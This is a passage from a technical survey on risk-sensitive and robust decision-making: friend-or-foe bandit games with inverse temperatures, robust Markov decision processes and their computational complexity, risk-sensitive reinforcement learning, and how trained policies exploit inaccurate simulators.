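Ortega and Legg compared two ways of playing 1,000 rounds. One agent chooses an arm by flipping a fair coin in every round, while the other pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Both use the arms about equally often, so they would earn the same from an indifferent bandit. Setting α to 0 fixes the agent's strategy, leaving only the bandit's best response to calculate. If β is −2 and the agent always pulls arm 2, the weight on arm 2 falls from 0.6 to $0.6\,e^{-2} \approx 0.08$, while the weight on arm 1 stays at 0.4. After normalising,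 the reward is behind arm 2 only 17% of the time.

| β | Coin flips | Always arm 1 | Always arm 2 | 500 rounds of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

If the agent chooses by coin flip, its expected reward is the same for both placements of the reward, so no bandit has a reason to leave its prior. When the agent's choices are predictable, the bandit can use them to decide where to place the reward, which helps the agent if the bandit is friendly and hurts it if the bandit is hostile.

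In equilibrium, an agent that can optimise perfectly always pulls arm 2 as long as β is above −0.41. Below that level, if the agent always pulled arm 2, the bandit would place the reward behind arm 1 more than half the time, so the agent has to randomise between the arms. At β = −2 it pulls arm 2 in 60% of rounds, the bandit places the reward behind each arm equally often, and the agent earns 0.50.

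This equilibrium is optimal for $J$, but $J$ also counts the adversary's penalty in the agent's favour, so it can differ greatly from the agent's average payoff. Suppose the prior for arm 2 rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and β stays at −2. In equilibrium the agent pulls arm 2 every time and earns 0.55. If it pulled arm 2 only 80% of the time, the bandit would move the reward less often and the agent would earn 0.64. So an agent that faces a real opponent of this kind, and can commit to a strategy, should not simply play the equilibrium.

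### Wide distributions are easier to shift

In the next experiment, the bandit has four arms with normally distributed payoffs, which Ortega and Legg truncated and divided into discrete steps. The average payoffs rise evenly from −0.2 to 0.2 while the standard deviations fall evenly from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest average is also the least variable. The agent is close to a perfect optimiser, with α = 30, and β ranges from −3 to 3.

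Near β = 0, the agent mostly pulls the arm with the highest average reward. When the environment opposes it, the agent mixes several arms. When the environment helps it, the agent settles on a single arm, but as β rises it switches to arms with larger variance, even though their average rewards are lower.

Ortega and Legg's explanation is that wide distributions are cheaper to shift. Moving a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by a distance $m$ takes $m^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so an arm with a standard deviation of 2 needs only a quarter as many nats as one with a standard deviation of 1. Without truncation, the environment's best response shifts the average of an arm by $\beta p\sigma^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent pulls it. Once the environment has responded, a perfect optimiser's objective is

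$$\sum_x\left[p_x\mu_x+\frac{\beta}{2}\,p_x^2\sigma_x^2\right]$$

where $\mu_x$ is the arm's original average. With a positive β, the squares favour putting all the probability on one arm, which is then worth $\mu+\beta\sigma^2/2$. The widest arm overtakes the steadiest at β = 0.27.

When β is negative, the squared terms make it worthwhile for the agent to spread its pulls. At β = −2, it pulls the four arms 8%, 14%, 26% and 52% of the time, in order from the most variable to the least. The foe then lowers every arm's average to −0.85. If the agent had pulled only the least variable arm, the foe would have lowered that arm's average to −1.8.

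An adversary in this game makes the agent randomise because it has to respond to the agent's action probabilities. The earlier adversaries, which tilted outcomes, responded to an action the agent had already chosen, so they did not have this effect.

### A classifier whose labels react

In Ortega and Legg's last experiment, the agent classifies 25 points on a square grid with a linear classifier, which separates them into two classes with a straight line. The agent chooses one of 625 classifiers, or randomises over them, and the environment chooses the labels by picking a classifier from the same set. The utility is the number of points on which the two classifiers agree. The environment's prior favours labels that agree with one particular classifier, while the agent initially gives every classifier equal probability.

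With an indifferent environment and α = 30, the agent learned a sharper classifier that made fewer mistakes far from the boundary. Ortega and Legg then fixed this classifier and made the environment hostile, to imitate an attack on a system after training. At β = −0.1, the environment moved the labels of one class towards the agent's decision boundary. At β = −1, it flipped the labels, causing nearly the largest possible error. An agent that could react, with α = 10, did significantly better against the same hostile environment by slightly randomising its classifier. When the environment was friendly, with β = 1, the agent and the environment both made sharper choices, and nearly all the labels matched.

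The adversarial environment at β = −1 is much stronger than the bandit with the same β, because utility here runs up to 25 instead of 1. Its penalty is only one correctly classified point per nat, and moving from equal odds on 625 classifiers to certainty about one takes just 6.4 nats, so it can change nearly all the labels. In the friendly environment, part of the agent's success comes from labels that moved to fit its answers. That part of the success would be worthless if the labels were supposed to record, say, which patients have a disease.

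Ortega and Legg leave open whether randomising the weights of a neural network would protect it against adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make the network fail. In their toy problem, as in Ortega and Lee's game, randomising works only because the opponent doesn't see the draw.

### A friend is no help without coordination

Suppose the agent and the environment each pick one of two options, the agent gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and both priors are uniform. With α = β = 10, there is one equilibrium in which both pick the first option more than 99.99% of the time, and another in which both pick the second equally often. Picking at random with equal probability is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because if one player slightly favors an option, the other favors it more strongly. If each player expects a different equilibrium, they almost never match, and the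 agent earns close to 0. It would earn 0.50 on average against an adversarial environment with β = −10.

Coordination becomes a problem only when the players are responsive enough. With even priors, coin flipping is the only equilibrium when αβ ≤ 4. Above 4, there is more than one equilibrium, and $J$ does not determine which one the players reach. Ortega and Legg illustrate their algorithm with an agent that starts at 90% on the first option and an environment that starts at 90% on the second. For α = β = 10, both players end up on the second option, but only because the agent updates first and moves towards the environment's option. If the environment updated first, both would end up on the first option, with the same value of $J$.

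A shared source of information can solve this problem. For example, two drivers who can both see the same traffic light need to know very little else about each other. Ortega and Legg show that if both players see some data before they choose, and we average $J$ over the possible data, the two KL terms become the mutual information between the data and each player's choice. The priors are then the players' average strategies, and α and β control how much of the data each player uses.

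Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, had earlier built the two extremes into a learning algorithm for repeated play. The agent keeps a value for every combination of its own and the other players' actions. It uses the largest value if the others are friends and the minimax value if they are foes. The method converges, but someone has to specify which players are friends, and the resulting policy need not be a best response to what the others do. Taking the largest value also assumes that a friend will aim for the same combination.

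Wang and Sandholm (2002) point out that even agents without conflicting interests may fail to learn the best joint policy if there are several equilibria, and that noisy payoffs in an unknown game make this worse. Their algorithm converges to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in team games, where all agents receive the same reward. Crandall and Goodrich (2010) want agents that meet a wide range of partners to coordinate and cooperate while maintaining security, a guarantee that their long-run average payoff stays above some minimum. They argue that being open to compromise can bring high payoffs but is also risky, and that security limits the risk. In the friend-and-foe game, an agent that wrongly sets β above zero has no such guarantee.

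### Learning the environment's attitude

The analysis so far takes β as given. In *Reactive bandits with attitude*, Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015) let the agent learn β from experience. The paper also introduced the normally distributed version of the game, with a single parameter for the bandit's attitude. Their agent uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, draws one set of values from it, plays the best strategy for those values, and updates the distribution with what it observes.

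In simulations on the paper's poster, the agent learned the environment's true attitude very quickly, and its mixed strategy converged to the optimal one. UCB1, a standard rule that pulls the arm with the most optimistic estimate, did not converge to the optimal proportions of pulls. The comparison is a little unfair because UCB1 was designed for indifferent bandits.

An agent can learn the environment's attitude faster when that attitude is stronger. Suppose that in the two-armed bandit with a prior of 0.4 and 0.6, the agent knows the prior, always pulls arm 2 and starts with even odds between the true value of β and 0. If the true value is −2, the agent needs about 18 pulls on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favor. If the true value is −0.1, it needs about 5,700.

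When the agent doesn't know the bandit's prior, it also has to vary its strategy. An arm that pays 17% of the time might belong to a hostile bandit with a prior of 0.6 or to an indifferent one with a prior of 0.17, and the agent can't tell which if it keeps using the same strategy, however many times it pulls the arm. Ortega and Legg therefore suggest inferring β and the prior together from a record of the agent's past strategies and the environment's moves.

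*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) argues that an adaptive environment changes nothing fundamental for Thompson sampling if the agent's model captures how the environment adapts. This condition is demanding, and the simulated bandits met it because they followed the agent's own model. Without such a model, the method can do very badly, for instance in a zero-sum game with unknown payoffs against an opponent that always plays the best response.

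Ortega and Legg also propose a test that doesn't need a model of the reaction. It estimates the mutual information between the agent's strategy and the environment's move, given the agent's action. If the environment doesn't react to the strategy, this is zero, because the strategy gives no further information about the move once the action is known. In the bandit with β = −2, when the agent pulls arm 2, the reward is there 60% of the time if the agent chose by coin flip and 17% of the time if it was certain to pull that arm. The action is the same in both cases, so the bandit must be reacting to the strategy.

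The test shows that an environment reacts to the agent but not whether it helps or opposes the agent, and it can raise false alarms. If an agent flips coins in the morning and plays predictably in the afternoon, and the payoffs happen to change at noon, the estimate will be positive even though the environment isn't reacting to the agent. Ortega and Legg note that learning an environment's attitude over many rounds requires further assumptions, such as that the environment doesn't change over time. An agent can avoid this error by randomly choosing which strategy to use in every round.

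### Agents that train with an environment that anticipates them

An agent can also become sensitive to risk without β in its objective. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) produced this sensitivity by making the training environment react to the agent. They started from meta-learning, which trains an agent with memory on many different tasks. Such an agent ends up acting like a Bayesian who weighs the possible tasks by their probability and judges actions only by their average reward.

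Grau-Moya and colleagues kept the learning algorithm and changed how the next state is chosen after each action. Their program draws ten candidate states from the ordinary dynamics and selects one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta V}$, where $V$ is the agent's current estimate of that state's value. A negative β therefore puts the agent in low-value states more often than the ordinary dynamics would. In pilot runs, they had taken the more extreme of two candidates, but this made the agents too sensitive to risk.

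Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the agents on a choice between two urns of ten marbles, where green pays 1, white 0 and red −1. One urn held only white marbles, and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures. Agents trained with β = −1 took the white urn most of the time. Agents with a higher β took the mixed urn more often, especially when its payoffs varied widely. The agents were not exactly neutral at β = 0, and the researchers suspect that the cause was either randomness in the training steps or a tendency to overestimate values. In another version, the agents saw only the marbles they drew, over 20 rounds. All agents with β at or below 0 began with the single-colour urn, which is sensible because one draw reveals everything about it.

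The same β produces more caution here than in the certainty equivalent. The agent learns the average payoff under the tilted odds, and nothing credits it with the adversary's penalty. For small β, its valuation is therefore approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[U]+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}[U]$$

which is twice the earlier discount for variance. Consider an urn with eight green marbles and two red ones, which pays 0.6 on average. At β = −1, its certainty equivalent is 0.18, but its average under the tilted odds is −0.30. An agent that goes by the certainty equivalent prefers this urn to a sure 0, and one that learned from fully tilted experience turns it down. (The ten candidates only approximate this tilt.) A value of β from one kind of agent can't simply be copied into the other.

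For ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues used disagreement between networks as a sign of ignorance. They trained 20 networks separately on urns with red, white and green marbles. The networks agreed about familiar urns but diverged when an urn contained a colour they had never seen. The researchers then trained a policy to choose between urns, and its only information about their contents was the average and spread of the networks' valuations. Its training included the familiar colours and blue marbles, which were new to the networks. The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to both the networks and the policy.

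The policy avoided yellow marbles if blue ones had given a reward of −1 in training, and preferred them if blue ones had given a high reward. The avoidance grew stronger as the number of yellow marbles increased. The same thing happened in a small grid world where the agent could collect coloured marbles. Agents with good experience of unfamiliar things picked up more of the new grey marbles and still avoided the red ones. Agents with bad experience left more grey marbles alone, and were slightly worse at collecting green ones because they had to walk around more obstacles.

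An agent's attitude to the unknown then depends on how earlier unknowns turned out, which seems a more reasonable basis for caution than a fixed β. But a single colour represented everything unfamiliar, and the experimenters chose its reward. It is also unclear how far these agents depart from expected utility, since each one maximises its average reward over its training experience, and a Bayesian who had met mostly unpleasant surprises would also expect more of them.

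### Treating an indifferent world as reactive

Most environments do not adapt to the agent's strategy. The next table uses a two-armed bandit as a simple example of what an agent loses by assuming that they do. It shows average payoffs for perfect optimisers that make different assumptions about the bandit.

| Assumption | Strategy | Friend (β = 1) | Indifferent | Foe (β = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
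| Foe with β = −2 | Arm 2 in 60% of rounds | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| No reaction | Always arm 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Friend who favours arm 1 | Always arm 1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Hedging against a foe loses 0.08 per round if the bandit is indifferent and gains 0.33 if it is a foe. If these are the only two possibilities, hedging is worthwhile when the chance of a foe is above about one in five. An agent that hedges also misses most of the reward a friendly bandit would have offered.

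With normally distributed payoffs, an agent loses more by wrongly expecting help than by wrongly expecting opposition. An agent that expects a helpful environment (β = 2) pulls the arm with the most variable payoffs. If the environment is actually indifferent, it averages −0.2 when it could have averaged 0.2. An agent that expects a hostile environment (β = −2) spreads its pulls across the arms and averages 0.10 in the same indifferent environment.

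Ortega and Legg conclude that an agent that doesn't distinguish finely between attitudes will play strictly suboptimal strategies, even when the environment is friendly. This is true of the four-armed bandit but not of every game. In the two-armed bandit, always pulling arm 2 is best whether the bandit is indifferent or friendly, so an agent gains nothing by telling those two attitudes apart.

An agent that hedges also takes longer to discover that hedging is unnecessary. If it flips a fair coin, it sees the same payoffs from all four bandits, so it never learns anything about β. If the bandit is indifferent, an agent that pulls arm 2 in 60% of rounds needs about 340 rounds to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against the bandit being a foe with β = −2, while one that always pulls arm 2 needs about 15. If the bandit is hostile, the agent that always pulls arm 2 loses about 6 rewards by the time it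 is equally sure of that. An agent that hedges against an indifferent bandit loses as much in 75 rounds, so playing predictably for a while is worth the risk if the game is long and no single round can ruin the agent.

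## Planning over many steps with a doubtful model and limited computation

The agents in the earlier games made a single decision or played the same round repeatedly. When one choice leads to another, the agent also has to allow for surprises and mistakes several moves ahead. The usual model of such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

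### Decision trees with a temperature at every node

We can draw a problem with a fixed number of steps as a tree, in which the agent moves at some nodes and the environment at others. Ortega and colleagues give every node its own inverse temperature. Call it $\kappa(s)$ for node $s$, so that κ is α where the agent moves and β where the environment does. If the move $x$ has prior probability $Q(x|s)$, pays $R(x|s)$ and leads to the node $sx$, the value of $s$ is

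$$F(s)=\frac{1}{\kappa(s)}\log\sum_x Q(x|s)\,e^{\kappa(s)\left[R(x|s)+F(sx)\right]}$$

This is the one-step certainty equivalent, with the values of later nodes counted among the payoffs. The agent computes it at the ends of the tree first and works back to the root.

Suppose an agent can go left, for an even chance of 0 or 10, or right, for an even chance of 4 or 5. Familiar decision rules then correspond to particular choices of α and β:

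| Rule | α | β | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectimax | ∞ | 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 1 |
| Minimax | ∞ | −∞ | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Limited agent, trusted model | 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 0.62 |
| Limited agent, risk-seeking | 1 | 0.1 | 6.20 | 4.51 | 0.84 |

A perfect optimiser uses expectimax when outcomes depend on chance and minimax when it faces an opponent. If every node has the same κ, the exponentials and logarithms cancel between levels, and the tree reduces to a single choice among complete paths. The order of moves therefore matters only where κ changes.

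The agent can also sample a path without computing any values, by extending rejection sampling to trees. It proposes a move at random and then requires $\kappa(s)/\kappa(sx)$ successes from the subtree below. (Ortega and colleagues invert this ratio in one formula, but their algorithm uses it correctly.) The algorithm fails when the sign of κ changes. For example, an agent with α = 1 might sit above an environment with β = −1 that gives a utility of 0 or 1 with equal prior probability. With a target utility of 1, the sampler should accept this branch with probability 0.54. The published version treats the adversarial environment as cooperative and accepts the branch with probability 0.68, which would be correct for β = +1.

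### The two-box choice as a tree

In the two-box choice, the agent first bets on a box. If it bets on the unknown box, the environment picks one of the 101 compositions, and then a ball is drawn at random. The composition and the draw need separate nodes because the agent distrusts only its beliefs about the composition.

If β is −2 at the composition node and 0 at the draw, the tree gives the same values as before, whichever colour wins. The unknown box is worth 0.42 and the known one 0.50. A perfect optimiser at the root bets on the known box, and an agent with α = 10 does so 69% of the time. An agent that re-solves its tree after each rule change may still abandon an earlier plan.

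Ortega and colleagues instead print the tree with the composition before the bet. Their agent still favours the known box for either colour, but its policy can now depend on the composition, as if it had looked inside the unknown box. With β = −2, a perfect optimiser in this tree picks the known box only 61% of the time, namely when the unknown box holds fewer winning balls. It values the whole choice at 0.60, more than the known box is worth. Putting the bet first describes Ellsberg's problem better.

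### Value iteration with α and β

A decision tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, and many problems have no last step. The usual solution is value iteration, which stores one value per state and updates all the values repeatedly until they converge. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2016) extended value iteration to an agent that has limited computation and distrusts its model.

Their agent has a belief $\mu(\theta|s,x)$ over models θ of what follows action $x$ in state $s$. Each update first values the action by tilting over these models:

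$$G(s,x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_\theta \mu(\theta|s,x)\,e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[R+\gamma F(s')\right]}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The update then combines the actions according to the agent's limits:

$$F(s)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_x Q(x|s)\,e^{\alpha G(s,x)}$$

A perfect optimiser with β near 0 is an ordinary Bayesian planner, and one with β at minus infinity plans for the worst model it considers possible.

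Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that, with bounded rewards, exactly one set of values satisfies both equations and that the updates converge to it. If no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value and all values start at zero, the error after $i$ rounds is at most $\gamma^i/(1-\gamma)$. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds bring it below 0.01. The bound does not depend on α or β, because a certainty equivalent never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Each round can still require a lot of computation, since the agent has to average over all the models for every state and action.

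The planner also treats its beliefs as fixed, so it never values an action for the information it might provide. Any exploration has to come from noise in the planner's choices or from optimism.

### Four routes through a grid

In the grid world that Grau-Moya and colleagues used to test this planner, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into a hole and loses 0.01 for each ordinary step. Both the goal and the holes send it back to the start. Some squares are chance tiles, which push the agent to a neighbouring square with probabilities it doesn't know. With γ = 0.9 and uniform beliefs about these tiles, the agents preferred the following routes:

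| | Pessimist (β = −400) | Optimist (β = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | Broad upper corridor | Broad lower corridor, with chance tiles |
| α = 11 | Narrow upper corridor, the shortest route without chance tiles | Narrow lower corridor, with two chance tiles |

At β = −400, the imagined adversary is penalized only 0.0025 units of reward for shifting the beliefs by one nat, so the pessimists plan for something close to the worst case. β determines whether the agent crosses the unknown tiles, and α determines whether it uses a narrow corridor, where one random move can put it in a hole. Both agents with α = 3 take a broad corridor to protect themselves from their own mistakes, like the agent that kept away from the cliff edge in the tests of G-learning.

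Grau-Moya and colleagues then ran each policy for 20,000 steps in a friendly and an unfriendly version of the grid, where each chance tile sent the agent to one particular neighbour 99.9% of the time. They reported the agents' routes but not their rewards, so the test doesn't show how much reward pessimism loses in the friendly version or saves in the unfriendly one. The pessimists' routes avoid the chance tiles, so the difference between the versions should mainly affect the optimists.

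### Doubt fades with data, and noise does not

In a second experiment, the agents updated their beliefs whenever they entered a chance tile and replanned at every step, for 300 steps. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared β = 0.2, 5 and 20 with α fixed at 12, and α = 5, 8 and 12 with β fixed at 0.2. Agents with a low α explored more because their moves were more random, but this could lower their rewards in the long run. Optimistic agents also explored a lot, but this did not permanently reduce their rewards, because the effect of β on beliefs fades as data accumulate. Strong optimism could still keep an agent on a bad policy. Early in the runs, the agent with the lowest β did better.

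A choice between two actions shows both effects. One action pays a sure 0.45. The other pays 1 or 0, and the agent starts with a uniform belief about its chance of winning. Suppose the agent tries the second action ten times and wins three times. Its mean estimate of the chance of winning is now 0.33, so an agent that trusts its model switches to the sure payoff. An agent with β = 20 still values the uncertain action at 0.52 and continues with it.

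Now suppose the true chance of winning is 0.8. After 80 wins in 100 tries, an agent with β = −2 lowers its estimate by only 0.002, compared with 0.08 before the first try. An agent with α = 5 that knows both values exactly still picks the worse action 15% of the time, and earns 0.05 less per round than a perfect optimiser for as long as it plays.

But the effect of β fades only if the agent collects the data. Before the first try, an agent with β = −2 values the uncertain action at 0.42. If it optimises perfectly, it takes the sure 0.45 in every round and never learns that the other action yields 0.8. All the learning runs used a positive β, so they did not test this case. Limited computation helps here because the same pessimistic agent with α = 5 would initially try the uncertain action 46% of the time.

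### What choices reveal about an attitude

An observer might want to infer α and β from the route an agent takes. Ortega and colleagues prove a result that limits how far this can go. Two decision problems are equivalent if they have the same prior, the same final choice probabilities and the same certainty equivalent $F$. For any problem with utilities $U$ and inverse temperature α, and any other nonzero temperature α′, there is an equivalent problem with the utilities

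$$V(x)=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}\,U(x)+\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}\right)F$$

The three options worth 0, 0.5 and 1 had a certainty equivalent of 0.65 at α = 2. With α′ = −2, the formula becomes $V=2F-U$:

| Option | $U$, with α = 2 | $V$, with α′ = −2 | Chance of choosing it, in both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.31 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Third | 1 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

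The two agents behave identically, even though one mostly picks the option it likes best and the other mostly picks the option it likes least. The same transformation works at every node of a tree, as long as the rewards change with the temperatures. Ortega and colleagues note that the transformation can turn a minimax problem into a risk-seeking one, in which the agent makes a harmful move in the hope that the environment will rescue it.

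This depends on the observer not knowing the utilities. If an experimenter sets the payoffs and is willing to treat them as utilities, the choice probabilities determine α. Choices between menus also help, as long as each option's utility stays the same across menus. If we remove the first option, the certainty equivalent rises to 0.81 for the first agent and falls to 0.50 for the second, so only the first agent would prefer the shorter menu.

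Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, build on this to infer from an agent's behaviour how it makes decisions. Because behaviour alone is known to reveal nothing useful about an agent unless the observer assumes something about how it plans, the observer fixes some parts of the model, such as the utility function a doctor ought to have, and estimates the rest. The planner tilts over actions and models as Grau-Moya and colleagues' does, so the estimates include how flexible the doctor's decisions are (α) and how optimistic the doctor's beliefs are (β). Jarrett and colleagues present the result as an "as-if" description, not a claim about what goes on in the doctor's head. If the observer has chosen the wrong utility function, part of that error will appear in the estimates as optimism or pessimism.

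### Robust Markov decision processes

A more common approach in operations research replaces the belief over models with a set of permitted ones. Garud Iyengar, and concurrently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, worked out value iteration for such robust Markov decision processes in 2005. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal{U}(s,x)$ of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and the agent maximises its reward under the worst of them:

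$$V(s)=\max_x\min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,x)}\left[R(s,x)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\right]$$

The equation assumes that the probabilities for each state and action can take their worst values independently of all the others, an assumption called rectangularity. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, point out that this assumption makes the agent more conservative than it would be if the probabilities were linked.

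A cyclist plans to ride to the next town and back on a day when the wind may blow either way. Each leg takes three hours against the wind and one hour with it, so the trip takes four hours in any steady wind. A planner that takes the worst case for each leg separately assumes a headwind both ways and allows six hours.

Estimation errors add up in a similar way. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an estimated success rate of 0.95, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.025. The estimated chance of completing the task is 0.60. Lowering every step's success rate by two standard deviations reduces that chance to 0.35, but ten independent errors of that size would almost never occur together. Lowering the estimate for the whole task by two of its own standard deviations gives about 0.50. Adjusting each step separately is therefore too pessimistic. The planner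 of Grau-Moya and colleagues has the same weakness when β is negative, because it tilts its beliefs separately for each state and action.

If the adversary chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action, it can respond to the action already taken, and some deterministic policy is optimal. If it must choose the probabilities for all actions in a state together, the agent may need to randomise, as in the games where the adversary could not see the result of the agent's random draw.

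### The cost of finding a robust policy

Independence between states and actions keeps the planning problem manageable. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved that when γ is fixed and the set limits how far each single probability can move, policy iteration, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy, is strongly polynomial. This means that the number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the probabilities have.

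*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sets that limit the total movement. It also showed that for most other distance measures in this family, such as Euclidean distance, finding the exact worst case is at least as hard as comparing sums of roots, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) then showed that a single linear program can represent the exact solution whenever linear constraints define the sets.

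No polynomial-time algorithm is known when γ is part of the input. Suilen and Pérez showed that one would also solve parity games in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. Zhong and Ye found that when nature must choose for all the actions in a state together, some problems with rational inputs have only one optimal policy, and its probabilities are irrational, so no linear program of their kind can produce it. The fast algorithms also cover only sets with flat sides, which excludes sets defined by a KL budget.

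### The cost of learning risk-sensitive values

An agent that has to learn the probabilities from samples faces a steeper cost if it tilts over outcomes. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that applies the exponential formula afresh at every step and can query a simulator for any state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

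$$e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$$

apart from factors that grow much more slowly. Earlier work had already proved that no algorithm can avoid this exponential in the worst case, but the best known method had twice the exponent. For an agent that only cares about the average, the requirement grows with the cube of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With |β| = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and 490 million at γ = 0.95.

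The exponential comes from the KL penalty on an adversary's changes to the transition probabilities. A single bad transition can do at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ of damage, because that is the most that future rewards can add up to. Making an event of probability $p$ certain incurs a penalty of $\frac{1}{|\beta|}\log\frac{1}{p}$, so the adversary can gain by doing this for events as rare as $e^{-|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$. The agent needs about $e^{|\beta|/(1-\gamma)}$ samples to see such an event even once.

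*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) has a similar result for tasks of fixed length, where the exponent is |β| times the largest total reward the agent can obtain. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) shows that the exponential is also unavoidable when an agent learns from a fixed set of past data. These are worst-case results, and a task without rare disasters may need far fewer samples. Still, the results raise a problem for using this formula as a remedy for ignorance, since the agent may need more data to apply it accurately than to learn an ordinary policy.

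### Learning without a model

Many reinforcement learning agents never build a model. They keep an estimate $V(s)$ of each state's value and correct it after every step by a fraction of the surprise δ:

$$\delta=R+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

This works for averages because each sample is right on average, but it fails for the exponential certainty equivalent because the logarithm is taken after averaging, so a single sample gives a biased estimate. In 2002 Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier proposed giving good and bad surprises different fixed weights, which produces cautious or bold agents but has no exact link to the certainty equivalent.

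Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a weight that varies smoothly with the surprise:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta\delta}}\,\delta$$

where η is the learning rate. At β = −1, a surprise of −1 has a weight of 1.46 and a surprise of +1 has a weight of 0.54, so bad news moves the estimate more. If the targets are normally distributed, the only value at which the expected correction is zero is the exact certainty equivalent, the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

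The rule is biased for other distributions. In a test with uniformly distributed samples, the estimates still rose with β but settled at the wrong values. For the gamble that pays 10 or 0, the rule balances at 3.70 when β = −0.1, close to the certainty equivalent of 3.80. When β = −1, it balances at about 0.001, far below the certainty equivalent of 0.69.

Delétang and colleagues trained agents with five values of β, from −0.8 to 0.8, to fetch a reward in a grid with water. Each step in the water lost a point, and half the time a wind pushed the agent in a random direction. Over 1,000 runs, the agent with β = 0 had the highest average return, and the share of time agents spent in the water rose with β. The risk-seeking agents took the short route beside the water, and the risk-averse agents took a longer one. The most cautious agent sometimes failed to reach the reward within the 25 steps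 allowed.

In a second test, agents chose between a sure payoff and a variable one for twenty rounds. As expected, agents with a higher β accepted a lower average from the variable option. Unexpectedly, the risk-averse agents chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs. Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation, but suggested that these agents may treat the environment as an adversary and mix their actions in response.

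They motivate the method with wrong assumptions, missing data and attacks, but the wind in their grid was none of these. It blew the same way throughout 500,000 training iterations, so the agents were avoiding a risk they had encountered many times.

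## Policies trained in inaccurate simulators

A robot that learns in a simulator, unlike the agents in that grid, faces model uncertainty, because its real floor, motors and sensors will differ from the simulated ones in ways that nobody has fully measured. Engineers accept this uncertainty because simulated practice is fast, cheap and safe. Ortega and Legg used simulator training as their example of model error, and researchers have tested it more than any other case.

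### How an optimiser exploits a simulator

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many inaccuracies in simulators. Most treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, although real parts bend and vibrate. They simplify the contact between foot and ground to save computing time. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so a real motor can be weaker than its simulated version when the robot accelerates hard.

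Training steers the robot towards errors that raise its score, just as it does with a faulty reward model, so these errors matter more than they would if the robot encountered them at random. Suppose a simulated floor pushes back slightly too hard when a foot lands at one unusual angle, which gives the robot an extra centimetre of travel. An ordinary gait lands at that angle once in 1,000 steps, so a comparison with recordings from a real robot would show almost no error. Because the extra distance raises the score, the robot gradually learns to land at that angle every time. It then travels 10 metres further per 1,000 steps in the simulator, but no further on a real floor.

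This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the policy can also steer towards situations where the simulator is wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the real world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's returns in the two. A small reality gap can cause a large performance gap. The return on the real robot is a better measure of successful transfer than a small performance gap, which is how they define it, because a robot that never moves would have no performance gap.

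*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that errors of this kind are nearly unavoidable. Suppose policies may change over time, two models rank them differently, and neither model rates them all equally. Then some policy is strictly better than another under one model and strictly worse under the other. Under these conditions, a simulator that makes some unequal policies look equal must also reverse the order of others. A similar result holds for large sets of policies that do not change over time.

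The reversal in the theorem may be arbitrarily small, and the two policies may both be useless gaits that training would never choose. The paper also shows that a short enough planning horizon rules out exploitation under a looser definition, which tolerates reversals up to a chosen size. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a prediction ten steps ahead is free of errors about 90% of the time, but one a hundred steps ahead is free of errors only about 37% of the time.

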